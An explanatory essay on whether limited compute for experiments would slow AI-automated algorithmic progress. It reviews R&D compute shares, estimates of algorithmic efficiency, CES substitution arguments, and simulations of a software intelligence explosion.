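# Compute bottlenecks on experiments as a brake on AI-automated algorithmic progress

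## Why AI research needs computing power for experiments

AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power (compute) and partly because researchers find methods that get more capability out of each chip, which is called algorithmic progress. Finding these methods takes research labor, meaning thinking, coding and judgment. It also takes chips, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. AI systems now do a growing share of the labor. If they came to do nearly all of it, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as companies could run copies of them. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion to follow, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace with no additional hardware. Others expect experiments to hold it back, because a larger number of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips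 to test their ideas.

### From an idea to a finished model

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, after each batch of training data. AdamW was the default optimizer for nearly a decade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Muon as its first serious challenger. An optimizer keeps a running average of recent adjustments, called momentum. Muon is based on the idea that AdamW rescales this average in a way that hides useful information about direction, and that evening out the average across directions should recover it.

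Researchers then had to implement Muon and test it. Early tests used NanoGPT, an open-source program for training small language models. For larger models, according to *MuonAll* (2025), a team led by J. Liu added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the update for each parameter. The team also ran a much bigger test, training Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters (about 3 billion active at a time), on 5.7 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Companies have since used Muon in the final training runs that produce released models. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4.

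It is still unclear how much compute Muon saves. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared the two at five model sizes from 100 million to 4 billion parameters, and Muon needed only 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same prediction error.

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of coming up with ideas and writing code for experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Technical primer* (2026) that agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Test runs, however, are limited by computing power. An agent can launch and monitor a run, but the run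 takes as long as the chips need, and a cluster has room for only so many runs at once.

The large runs that confirm a result use the most compute, and skipping them is risky. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Anson Ho cites this remark in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, and adds that small tests can also make useful methods look unhelpful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or training it to reason before it answers, would plausibly have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), but both became very important in larger models.

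### Where the chips go

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of compute in its model of AI progress. Training compute is used for the final training run, experimental compute for testing research ideas, and inference compute for running existing models. AI agents that do research run on inference compute, so they use the same stock of chips as the experiments they propose. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large that share is at any company.

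The split between final runs and everything else is better known. Epoch AI (2025), in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and a research item spread over several years, which Epoch AI counted as $2 billion. Training and research together make about $5 billion for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced around that time cost roughly a tenth of this total. The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips and 90 to 165 days.

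*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the R&D compute spending they disclosed when they went public in January 2026. Two public accounts of single projects give more detail. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the speech model Moshi.

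| Developer or model | Share going to final training runs | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $5 billion of R&D compute |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | $216 million of R&D compute |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | $141 million of R&D compute |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 8.34 million chip-hours |
| Moshi | under 4% | all compute for the project |

At the companies, the remainder pays for synthetic training data and models that are never released, as well as experiments. The dollar figures probably also overstate how much computation goes into research, since experimental jobs leave chips idle more often than final runs do. MiniMax's high figure depends on an uncertain estimate for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, Denain and Wu get about 12%, close to the other two companies.

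Still, five developers of very different sizes all spent most of their compute on something other than the final run. The Olmo 3 records indicate why. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, but more than 91% in each of the post-training stages that shape its behavior. The final runs in those later stages are mostly small, and the team tried many candidates for each. In an earlier project with a simpler pipeline, development took only about half of the total, according to Morrison and colleagues.

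Counting only final training runs can therefore mislead. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending had risen from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

### How fast the algorithms improve

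Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose reaching a test score takes 9 million chip-hours. After a threefold gain in efficiency, it takes 3 million. The developer can also still use 9 million and get a model that would have taken 27 million under the old methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

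Other estimates of the yearly gain run from under twofold to sixtyfold. The most cited study, by Ho and colleagues (2024), found a threefold gain for pretraining, with a 95% interval that later data widened to between 1.5 and 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that land near three- or fourfold, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest range, 16- to 60-fold. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

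Much of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different things. Gundlach held the training data and model size fixed. MIRI measured catch-up, the decline in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had reached, and included post-training. Only MIRI's broader definition counts better data as progress, and better data may account for most of that progress. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what forecasters credit to algorithms is improvement in data.

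The evidence is also thin. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. Ho, at Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month would produce an absurd gain of 5 to the twelfth power, or about 244 million, in a year. Elaborate statistical models have problems too. One that Ho worked on relied on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any moment, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

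A last reason is that some algorithmic innovations help more in larger training runs, so progress could slow if compute stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small models. Even after adding innovations from the wider literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the total gain over those years. They traced much of the gap to methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas with more compute.

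### Bakers and ovens

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a household heats with a gas boiler and a wood stove. If gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to wood, and the household responds by using 20% more wood per unit of gas, the elasticity is about 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes.

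If bakers' wages fell by 10% relative to the cost of ovens, a bakery might raise its ratio of bakers to ovens by only 2%, because bakers can't bake without ovens. That is an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and they create bottlenecks. If the bakery keeps hiring bakers without adding ovens, its output levels off near the ovens' capacity.

Those who expect a compute bottleneck point out that machine learning is an empirical science. No theory reliably predicts how a change to the training recipe will affect a large model, so researchers have to learn by running experiments, which require chips. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI has sped up research a great deal, but still argues that AI assistance speeds up only the research work, that the easiest ideas get used up first, and that every later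 experiment draws on the same limited compute.

One counterargument is that better researchers get more from each experiment. They choose more promising ideas, find the smallest test that will settle a question, catch bugs before launch and stop runs that are going nowhere. There is waste to cut, since debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's compute. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the skill of stopping early by showing language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asking them to forecast the rest. In a pilot on groups of related pretraining runs, they used one model's forecasts to choose a single run per group to continue. The chosen runs finished very close to the best available result, with 33.5% to 42.6% less training budget than the simpler rule of continuing the current leaders would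 have needed. However, no forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail.

Savings of that size would let a lab do 1.5 to 1.7 times as many runs on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the saving equals four to six months of new chips, and a lab can make it only once, so it would not sustain years of acceleration. Those who think research labor can substitute for compute have more reason to hope for gains from choosing better ideas, which have no such obvious limit, though nobody has a comparable measurement of them. Better data might also help, if AI systems can produce it without ever larger runs.

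Past progress does not settle the dispute, because no leading lab has yet had its supply of researchers grow rapidly while its supply of chips stayed flat. Staff at the leading companies roughly doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and compute grew at least as fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

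### What rides on the answer

Governments may one day want to create that situation on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). In their statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter, they warned that society may need the option to buy time. Restricting chips is an obvious way to slow research, since chips are physical objects. According to Clark, better technical tools would give policymakers more options, including a sudden, coordinated intervention on global compute and a slowdown or halt in the production of the most advanced chips.

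Suppose a government froze the chip supply to hold AI near one capability level. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips would do the work of 27 times as many, or 1,000 times as many if the yearly gain were tenfold. If experiments are the bottleneck, the freeze would also slow the search for better algorithms, however many AI systems companies put to work on it, and capabilities would rise slowly at most. If AI labor can largely replace experiments, capabilities would keep climbing on the existing chips, and the government would have to shrink the stock every year or restrict the research.

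## The economic argument that fixed compute limits the pace of research

Whether a chip freeze would also slow the search for better algorithms depends on how well research labor can replace experiments. Economists have a standard tool for this kind of question, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, and people on both sides of the debate have used it. For AI research, the formula is:

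Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labor and Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. The parameter ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. ρ is negative when compute and labor are complements, zero when σ is 1, and positive when they are substitutes. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labor.

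### The ceiling

K and L are both scaled to equal 1 today, so Y is 1 as well. If K stays at 1 while L grows and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is a small fraction. The labor term then shrinks toward zero too, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ), the upper limit on the pace of research however much labor is added.

The case ρ = −1 corresponds to research done in two stages, where neither stage can shorten the other. Suppose every advance takes a week of thinking and coding, then a week of running experiments. Unlimited labor eliminates the first week, so research goes at most twice as fast, which matches the formula's 0.5^(−1) = 2. If experiments take two weeks out of every three, α is 2/3 and the ceiling is 1.5. When ρ is between −1 and 0, the ceiling is higher because extra labor can also partly substitute for experiments, for example by choosing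 better ones.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling if α = 1/2 | Ceiling if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times today's pace | 58 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

At the starting point, the weight α is the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute grows by 1%. A lab that spends its research budget well divides it so that another dollar on either input brings the same amount of progress, and α then equals compute's share of the budget. Equal spending on compute and researchers gives an α of 1/2, and spending two dollars on experimental compute for every dollar on researchers gives 2/3. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from 1/2 to 2/3 cuts the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. Most of the debate is about ρ, but this change in α lowers the ceiling as much as moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.34 would.

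At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α). Enough labor can then produce any speedup, although with α at 1/2 it takes 100 times the labor to go ten times as fast.

### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this reasoning against the idea of a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI thought such an explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but researchers also need data from experiments. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at roughly three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it isn't enough to estimate how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

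There was no good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI took one from manufacturing, where machines and buildings play the part of chips. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, had put the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch AI wrote that an elasticity this low would already make a software intelligence explosion fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient. At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43, and the ceiling is about 5 if α is 1/2. (Rounding ρ to −0.4 gives the 5.7 in the table.)

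Oberfield and Raval got their figure by comparing factories in places with different wages. Where labor costs more, plants use more machinery per worker, and plants that already rely on machinery gain business from those that don't. In the 2021 published version of the paper, they revised the range to 0.5–0.7. That would put the ceiling between 2 and 5, which makes the case for a bottleneck somewhat stronger.

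Epoch AI also argued that specialized software and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. It made this observation in early 2025, when AI did much less of the work than it does now. Epoch AI called the evidence low-quality and accepted that σ might be 1 or more in AI research. It concluded only that people should treat a software intelligence explosion as unlikely by default.

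### Does the factory estimate carry over?

The fullest reply is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson takes the ceiling seriously as a precise form of the skeptics' worry, but he gives several reasons to think ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in a factory.

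He first points out that estimates of ρ are messy, but correcting them has tended to make the bottleneck look worse. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers tend to drop estimates that come out negative by chance and keep those that come out too high by chance. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the better methods lowered it to 0.3. With α at 1/2, the ceiling falls from about 500 to 2 and then to 1.3.

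A more serious problem is how far the estimates have to be extrapolated. According to Davidson, economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by several powers of ten. Over a twofold range, different values of ρ predict nearly the same output. If α is 1/2 and capital is fixed, doubling labor raises output by 38% at ρ = −0.4, by 40% at −0.2 and by 41% at 0. But as labor keeps growing, output is capped at 5.7 times its starting level in the first case and 32 times in the second, and has no cap in the third. Economists can estimate σ better from how firms respond to prices, but only near the current mix of inputs, and nobody knows whether it would stay the same with a thousand times as much labor per chip. This is a good reason to put little weight on Epoch AI's number,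 but not to expect a higher one, since σ could also fall as labor grows.

Davidson next argues that bottlenecks ease with time. If a factory doubles its workforce tomorrow, the new workers have no machines to use, but over the years people invent ways of working that suit having more workers per machine. Davidson takes this idea from the economist Charles Jones. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, progress might speed up only a little until they had reorganized research around abundant labor. Fast-thinking AIs might do that in days or weeks.

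Economists do find higher elasticities over longer periods. For individual plants, Oberfield and Raval estimated 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, and Gechert and colleagues found that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. But Davidson needs σ to get very close to 1, and Gechert and colleagues conclude that the evidence "emphatically rejects" Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). Oberfield and Raval also worked out that if σ starts below 1 and a change in prices leads people to invent new technology, σ ends up between its starting value and 1. This raises the ceiling and may or may not remove it.

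The theoretical case for an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 comes from Jones's *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. Jones showed that the long-run production function is Cobb-Douglas if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which extremely good ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. Growiec (2006) found that the result also depends on assuming that an idea's benefit to labor is independent of its benefit to capital. Without that assumption, the long-run function can be CES instead. The argument also faces a practical difficulty for AI, because AI researchers would have to run experiments to find out whether a new way of organizing research works.

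Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which enough AI researchers could replace the chips entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He says this would not be feasible in practice. It would also be self-defeating during a compute freeze, because AI researchers themselves run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment they replaced.

Another objection is that the formula gives too little weight to labs' ability to switch methods. When ρ is negative, a scarce input limits overall progress, but there may be several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Davidson suggests designing much better experiments, drawing conclusions from small ones, improving scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), or training new models on data from existing ones. Labs would shift their effort to whichever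 route needed the least compute.

Something similar happens in manufacturing. When wages rise, some production moves to plants that use more machinery. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of all substitution to such moves, which raise the elasticity from 0.3–0.5 within plants to 0.5–0.7 for the whole sector. Having a choice of routes therefore raises σ in manufacturing, but not to 1. In AI research, the effect depends on how much progress a single route can deliver. Better scaffolding gets more out of an existing model, but nobody has shown that it could supply years of progress without better underlying models.

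### Smarter workers and a gut check

Economists' estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would improve in quality as well as number, and Davidson expects improvements in quality to be less bottlenecked. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast, though none of them had seen such a situation. If that guess is right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with α at 1/2, because those values would cap the speedup at 5.7 times, less than excellent human researchers alone would achieve.

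The argument also depends on how greater intelligence affects research. If it only lets a researcher do the work of more people, it adds to L without raising the ceiling. The same is true of faster thinking, which shortens the gaps between experiments but not the experiments themselves. Intelligence raises the ceiling when it makes each chip-hour more informative, for example by finding a test that settles a question with a tenth of the compute. In the formula, this is equivalent to having more K.

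Davidson gives more weight to the implied ceilings, which he finds too low to believe. He thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up algorithmic progress by more than 10 times, and probably by more than 30. They could improve every part of the training process, come up with far better ideas and stop failing runs early. Most of this has no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

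Epoch AI followed the usual order of reasoning, estimating ρ and deriving a ceiling from it. Davidson instead starts with an intuition about the ceiling, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and derives a value of ρ. He says that a skeptic could reasonably just accept a low ceiling. To match ten times the compute, a lab would need four to six separate savings that multiply together, each as large as the one in Zhao and colleagues' pilot on choosing which runs to continue.

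The value of ρ that Davidson infers also depends on α, which he sets at 1/2. If α were 2/3, a ceiling of 30 would require a ρ of about −0.12. He adds that the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown more than a thousandfold. He seems to understate the difference, since by the formula a thousandfold increase in labor makes research about 10 times as fast when ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast when ρ is 0.

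### From a faster pace to an explosion

The CES formula gives the pace of research at one moment. What happens afterwards depends on whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both parts into one model. They write A for the quality of algorithms and F for research effort, which they calculate with the CES formula. The rate at which A increases is then:

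θ × A^φ × F^λ

θ (theta) is a constant. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for the waste that comes from many researchers working at once. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the progress, and a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on progress. φ (phi) describes how hard new ideas are to find. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last; when it is above 1, each takes less. Whitfill and Wu call the weight on compute γ (gamma), and it does the same job as α.

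Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, the amount of research labor depends on A, because doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, which holds the number of chips constant, whether the growth rate of A would rise without limit depends on σ.

If σ is below 1, research effort levels off as it approaches its ceiling. The growth rate can then keep rising only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then cause an explosion even without AI.

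If σ is 1, effort F grows as A^(1−γ), which is less than proportional to A because compute is fixed. An explosion then requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is above 1, labor can eventually replace compute, so the factor (1 − γ) drops out and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1.

These conditions are easier to compare in terms of the returns to research, the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. In this model the returns are λ/(1 − φ). With σ above 1, an explosion needs returns above 1. With σ at 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, it needs returns above 2 if γ is 1/2 and above 3 if γ is 2/3, so fixed compute is a real obstacle even though there is no ceiling. Davidson thinks the returns are "comfortably good enough" in that case. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as mixed even for the easier condition, φ + λ above 1.

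A ceiling rules out endless acceleration but still allows a burst. Suppose algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year when unlimited AI labor arrives overnight, and the ceiling is 5.7. Suppose φ is 0 and λ is 1, so that the returns to research are exactly 1 and a given effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year. In the first year, algorithms become about 7 times as efficient instead of 3. Because the same yearly addition is then a shrinking share of the total, the gain falls to 1.9-fold in the second year and 1.5-fold in the third. After three years, algorithms are about 20 times as efficient as at the start. They would be 27 times as efficient if the old threefold rate had continued, though labs had sustained that rate by adding chips and staff every year.

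In this example, growth returns to its original rate once algorithms are 5.7 times as efficient, which happens within the first year. Epoch AI may have had this in mind when it wrote that an explosion would fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement. Davidson could not work out where the tenfold figure came from.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year, without needing more hardware. Effective training compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so with hardware fixed, the whole gain has to come from algorithms. At threefold a year, this would take more than ten years. A ceiling of 32, the low end of what Davidson finds plausible, is far too low. Under the example's assumptions, it would produce a 36-fold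 gain in the first year, and doubling the returns to research would raise this only to about 350-fold. For an explosion to happen, ρ would have to be much closer to zero, the returns to research would have to be much higher, or K would have to grow even though the number of chips does not.

### What counts as an experiment

Davidson argues that K would grow. Researchers need chips only to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Experiments and labor would then increase together.

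In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity. If the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers both grow in proportion to A, the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 for every value of σ, and the dispute about factories no longer matters. The two might not grow equally fast, though, because experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers run on inference compute. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for one may not do much for the other.

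Skeptics can reply that the extra experiments would become less useful as models advance, because researchers need to know what works in the newest and largest models, not in models of last year's capability. On this view, the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which are test runs whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest training runs. Davidson gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a lab's compute, which the lab can run only 100 of at a time, no matter how good its algorithms are.

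Whitfill and Wu built a second version of their model on this idea. It replaces experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which equals experimental compute divided by training compute, times a factor x. Better algorithms make both kinds of compute go further by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change and the ceiling returns. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. When they fitted both versions to data from AI companies, compute and labor came out as substitutes in the raw-compute version and as strong complements in the near-frontier version.

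The raw-compute version with a low σ also fits poorly with how labs behave. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers were strong complements, labs would have needed only a little more compute per researcher, and compute's share of their research budgets would have fallen. Instead, labs have kept spending heavily on compute and asking for more. Either compute substitutes well for labor, or useful experiments keep getting bigger, so that labs must buy more compute just to run the same number.

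Davidson also argues against the near-frontier version. He writes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

This is strong evidence against the strictest form of the claim, in which progress moves in step with the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because research staff grew over the same decade, and in the CES formula more labor can make up for fewer experiments as long as the ceiling is some way off. Davidson also counts experiments worldwide, while a lab's researchers are limited by their own lab's chips. Nobody has published a yearly record of how many near-frontier experiments individual labs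 could run, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant ratio of experimental to training compute.

Growing training runs may also have hidden a slowdown. If much of past progress came from methods that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, labs could have kept gaining from older ideas even as experiments became scarcer and new ideas came more slowly.

If compute were frozen, a lab could stop trying to build more capable models and instead use better algorithms to train equally capable ones with less compute. Its largest training runs would shrink, so it could run more experiments of a comparable size. For a while, the lab would have more AI researchers, each needing less compute to run, but they would be no smarter than before.

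A lab that did want smarter models would need x to rise, since doubling x has the same effect as doubling experimental compute. Davidson expects that AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute, while Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume that they would be no better at this than people. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that, roughly, the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which favors the skeptics. If that also holds for future ideas, small experiments would be least reliable for the most important discoveries.

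## Simulations of AI progress with compute held fixed

Several groups have simulated the feedback loop in which better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. These simulations estimate how fast the loop runs at first and whether each cycle takes more or less time than the one before.

### When the loop speeds up

Most of these models build on an equation for the growth of ideas that Jones published in 1995, which Whitfill and Wu also used. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines it with the Cobb-Douglas formula and keeps experimental compute constant. As in Whitfill and Wu's version with σ at 1, an explosion then requires φ + (1 − α)λ to be above 1, where φ describes how hard new ideas are to find, λ allows for duplicated work and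 α is the weight on compute. An equivalent condition is that r is above 1, where

r = (1 − α)λ / (1 − φ)

r counts how many times the quality of algorithms, A, doubles when the total research labor ever spent doubles and experimental compute stays the same. It equals the returns to research multiplied by labor's weight in the formula, so returns of 2.4 and a weight of 1/2 give an r of 1.2. Each doubling of cumulative labor then makes algorithms 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as good, and the same chips supply 2.3 times as much labor for the next round. At an r of 0.8 they supply only 1.7 times as much, and the next doubling takes longer.

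Eth and Davidson made this threshold central to the debate in an earlier 2025 paper, which argued that a software intelligence explosion is plausible once AI has fully automated AI research. They estimated r by comparing how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research inputs grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4, almost entirely above the threshold. Forethought discussed two physical obstacles in separate notes, one by Davidson on experimental compute and ρ and another on the time it takes to train each new model.

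Jones's equation tracks how discoveries change later research inputs, which a CES formula alone does not. Research could be hard to speed up this month and still accelerate over several years, if better algorithms kept reducing the compute that experiments need. But combining the equation with the Cobb-Douglas formula also removes the ceiling on research effort, and the results are sensitive to this choice at Davidson and Houlden's middle values. With φ at 0.75, λ at 0.6 and α at 1/2, φ + (1 − α)λ equals 1.05, barely above 1. If compute and labor were complements, labor's contribution would shrink as labor became abundant. The sum would fall toward 0.75 and growth would slow, unless better algorithms also allowed more experiments on the same compute.

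### Four doublings by hand

Davidson and Houlden turn the equation into a rule that needs only a pocket calculator. Each time A doubles, the time required for the next doubling gets multiplied by

2^(1 − φ − (1 − α)λ)

They count an improvement as one doubling if it is worth as much as having twice as many copies of the AI researchers. They think algorithms have recently improved by one doubling every three months. Their middle guess is that fully automating research would make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take 11.4 days.

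Suppose two labs start at that speed, with φ at 0.75 and λ at 0.6, and differ only in how much experiments matter. In the first, compute has a weight of 1/2, which makes r 1.2 and the exponent −0.05, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. In the second, compute has a weight of 2/3, which makes r 0.8 and the exponent +0.05, so each doubling takes 3.5% more time.

| Doubling | Days needed if r = 1.2 | Days needed if r = 0.8 |
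|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| All four | 43 | 48 |

Both labs now have algorithms 16 times as good as at the start, and one reached that point five days before the other. After watching them for a month and a half, an observer would have trouble telling which one was heading for an explosion.

The difference between the two labs becomes large later. Davidson and Houlden assume that algorithms have supplied half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half, so a year of overall progress corresponds to eight doublings. Three years' worth of progress, or 24 doublings, takes 189 days at an r of 1.2 and 420 days at 0.8. Ten years' worth, or 80 doublings, takes 314 days at 1.2 and 13 years at 0.8. At an r of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 335 days, and algorithms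 would then be infinitely good. Real algorithms must reach some limit before that, so a useful simulation has to include one.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's full model adds such a limit. With every doubling, r falls by a constant amount, and it reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. They then drew values at random from these ranges and ran the model for each draw:

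| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of algorithmic progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of research from instantly doubling labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At least three years of overall AI progress took place within one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18%. For a four-month window, the shares were 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to trust one significant figure at most.

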